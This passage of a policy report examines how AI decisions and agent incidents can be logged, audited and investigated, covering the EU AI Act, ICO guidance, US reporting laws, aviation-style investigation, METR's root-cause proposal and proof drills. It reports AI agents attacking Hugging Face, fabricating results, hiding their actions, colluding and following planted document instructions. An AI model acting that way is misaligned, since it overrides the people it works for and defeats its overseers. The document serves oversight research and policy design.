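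Article 86 also doesn't require the explanation to come from records made at the time, so a lender could comply with a clear account written after the complaint arrived. The applicant would have trouble checking that account, but a regulator with access to the log could compare the two. The right to an explanation also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that this limits the right's practical effect, because the EU's data-protection law contains an equivalent right.

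### When the EU duties begin

*AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from KAN, a German body concerned with safety standards, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which most of the AI Act would apply. That was correct at the time, but the July 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late.

| Duty | Date |
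|---|---|
| Logging, retention and access to logs, for listed uses such as credit and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Incident reports (Article 73) and explanations (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The last row is misleading on its own. The amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Another provision exempts the operators of systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start, unless they significantly change the design after that date. On a literal reading, Articles 73 and 86 are in force but will apply to almost no systems before December 2027.

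The exemption could last indefinitely for a company that starts using a recruitment system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design. A public authority using the same system would have until August 2030 to comply.

### The UK regulator's criteria for human review

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concentrates on whether human review works in practice. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO expects organisations to document how they sample decisions, how many they check, what accuracy they aim for and how much error they will tolerate. It lets each organisation set the numbers.

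The ICO expects reviewers to have relevant training, a manageable caseload, independence and some influence over senior managers. The organisation should be able to reopen a group of decisions if one reviewer proves unreliable. The ICO warns that a review without real scrutiny may breach data-protection law, because people may lose their right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.

Organisations should log every case in which a reviewer overrules the AI, with the reasons. This requirement is particularly useful to an outside auditor, who can compare the log with the reviewer's claims. If 2% of a system's decisions are faulty and a reviewer claims to catch 70% of the faults, the reviewer should overrule about 1.4% of decisions. The chance of no overrides in 300 cases would be 0.986³⁰⁰, or about 1.5%. An empty log after 300 cases would be evidence that the reviewer catches fewer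 faults than claimed, or that the system makes fewer than assumed.

The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation feeds in deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. This is similar to planting cases with known answers. The ICO lists it as optional.

### American reporting laws and voluntary audits

California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering developers of the most capable models, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Sending a report under either law doesn't by itself bring an outside investigator into the company.

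In May 2026, Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* pointed out that no federal framework required companies to accept independent assessment of the risks from models they use internally. It warned that companies often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased research model, supports that concern.

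On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord isn't legally enforceable. An external auditor would add little if the company decided what to examine, which records to supply and whether to publish the result.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a precedent, in which a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems.

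An evaluator who is already working inside the company when something goes wrong can ask for logs before the company deletes them, and knows which other records should exist. But an evaluator who works beside the staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them, and may lose access for criticising them. A fixed appointment that the company can't end early, and a right to report to a regulator, would reduce both problems.

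American courts already review decisions by government agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record a court sees, documenting each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. A sufficiently important change of model would require a new public process, as amending a rule can. Courts would give more weight to a decision if the agency had audited its AI against set standards.

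Relying on an audit would spare judges from assessing the model themselves, and one audit could support thousands of decisions. But it could also hide individual mistakes. An agency might pass an audit with a 2% error rate, and the audit wouldn't show whether a particular person's claim was among the errors. The court would still need the record of that person's case.

### The aviation model

People who want stronger powers for AI investigators often point to aviation. Large passenger aircraft must carry recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound and are built to survive a crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the recorders after an accident. The board is independent of the airline and the aviation regulator. The manufacturer and the airline usually supply specialists, but the board leads the investigation and publishes the report.

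International rules, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, make preventing accidents the sole purpose of an air accident investigation and exclude assigning blame. American law also keeps a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on an accident out of civil suits for damages. These rules are meant to help pilots and engineers speak more openly by making their answers less likely to get them fired or sued. Police and courts can still seek to establish blame in separate proceedings. The NTSB can't order an airline to change anything, so it relies on recommendations that regulators and companies may reject.

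An AI version would need compulsory logs with agreed contents, an investigator whom the company doesn't choose, and a legal right to the records. The comparison is inexact in several ways.

An AI company usually keeps its logs in its own databases and could alter them unless someone outside the company holds checkpoints. A crash investigator, by contrast, can take a flight recorder away from the wreck. Flight recorders also store a standard set of measurements, while the EU hasn't yet settled what most high-risk AI systems should log.

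Reviewers need random samples of AI decisions as well as accident cases, because a system that waits for accidents would miss many failures. These failures can be harder to notice than a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Faulty benefit decisions can go unnoticed for years.

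Separating a review from blame works better in some cases than in others. Engineers may speak more freely about a failed safeguard if nobody can use their answers against them. But a person wrongly refused a benefit wants an admission of error and compensation, and an investigation limited to prevention would provide neither. One body could study the fault while another decides what each claimant is owed, as long as the second body can obtain the underlying records.

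Unlike air crash investigators, who cannot fly a wrecked aircraft again, AI investigators can run a preserved model many times and change one condition at a time. They lose this advantage if they take only transcripts from the company.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

After OpenAI's admission in July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies track incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. METR said independent researchers should ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 such incidents at the major developers, including fabricated results and attempts to hide what an agent had done.

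METR wants an investigation to establish how bad the behaviour was and what caused it. To judge severity, investigators would examine which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would also examine whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fix would remove the cause.

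Each kind of access METR asks for serves a different purpose.

| Access | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations, and what changes it |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | What the agents did and how their stated reasoning developed |
| Interviews with staff | What people knew and which safeguards they had switched on |
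| AI searches of the training data | How often similar incidents occurred during training |
| Training again without some of the data | Whether that data contributed to the behaviour |

In August, the investigators at OpenAI had transcripts and answers from staff, but they could not run the main model or examine how training had produced the behaviour.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* helps explain why transcripts aren't enough. It divides the causes of incidents into system-related factors (such as dangerous training data), contextual factors (such as malicious instructions planted in a document) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). Suppose the bank's agent searched the sanctions list for the wrong name. The transcript might show that the name came from a planted instruction, or that the agent confused two customers. It couldn't show that training had rewarded the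 agent for finishing quickly. Only the supplier's records or experiments on the model might reveal that. The paper therefore recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and give them to investigators on request.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Retraining the model without part of the data is likely to be the most expensive step, so it makes sense only when an investigator has a specific suspicion to test.

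The proposal's main weakness is that, unless a law or contract requires otherwise, the company decides which incidents are serious, whom to invite and when to withdraw access. METR also has an interest in the outcome, since it does this kind of work. Its list of what an investigator needs would still be just as useful to a regulator with legal powers.

### Proof drills

A reviewer's powers are of little use if the organisation can't find the records. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on governance for large software systems, proposes testing this in advance. In a proof drill, a team has a fixed time to reconstruct one recent decision that AI influenced. It must produce a short case file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The file needs:

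1. the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times;
2. the model version, instructions and settings in force that day, and who approved any important change to them;
3. the information that shaped the decision and where it came from;
4. the person responsible for review, the checks that took place and any later changes.

Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour limit as a starting point for some kinds of work, to be set according to the risk. A failed drill is a sign of a weakness that someone has to fix before the organisation repeats the drill, but it isn't proof of wrongdoing.

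The bank would have failed a drill on the disputed dismissal because its log had no field for an analyst's approval and omitted the name used in the sanctions search. A drill before the first dispute would have exposed both gaps in time to correct them for future alerts.

The regulator or a random-number generator should pick the cases for a drill, because the bank's compliance department may choose easy ones. Some cases should come from near the end of the retention period, because a drill on last week's decision doesn't test whether the bank can find one from five months ago.

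Passing a few drills is weak evidence about the whole system. If the bank passes twelve random drills in a row, it might still be unable to reconstruct as many as 22% of its cases, since a bank with that failure rate would pass all twelve about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). A drill tests only whether the file is complete and checkable. A false entry could pass unless the reviewer compares it with an outside record, and the decision itself may be bad even if the file is perfect.

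### Confidentiality, security and cost

Companies object that transcripts contain trade secrets, customers' personal details and sometimes passwords or working attack methods. Sending copies to an auditor or regulator creates another place they could be stolen from. These are good reasons to control how reviewers see the records, but they do less to justify denying access.

The objections are strongest against publication, since an investigator bound by confidentiality can read a transcript that the public can't. The AI Act requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. It also lets them examine training data remotely and access source code only as a last resort. Bouzoukas accepts redaction and structured summaries in a case file if a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence.

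A company's secrets are better protected when investigators work on its premises than when it sends them copies of its records. But investigators then depend on the company's computers, and the company may be able to see what they search for. They should at least keep their own list of which records they requested and which they received, and store it where the company can't change it.

Readers of the published report can't judge what a company has removed from it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with the same kind of assurance about redactions as METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One reader of the attack report objected that nobody could call the investigation independent because OpenAI had the right to redact. A regulator allowed to compare the private and public versions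 could check the redactions without publishing the secrets, which would meet part of that objection.

The cost of review is a better reason to choose cases carefully than to avoid review. A bank can afford a monthly proof drill and a random sample of dismissals, but few organisations could pay for months of experiments on a model after every mistake. They could reserve those experiments for incidents that caused serious harm or that the records can't explain. Companies still need to keep the logs and model versions for every case during the retention period, so that they can run the experiments if needed.
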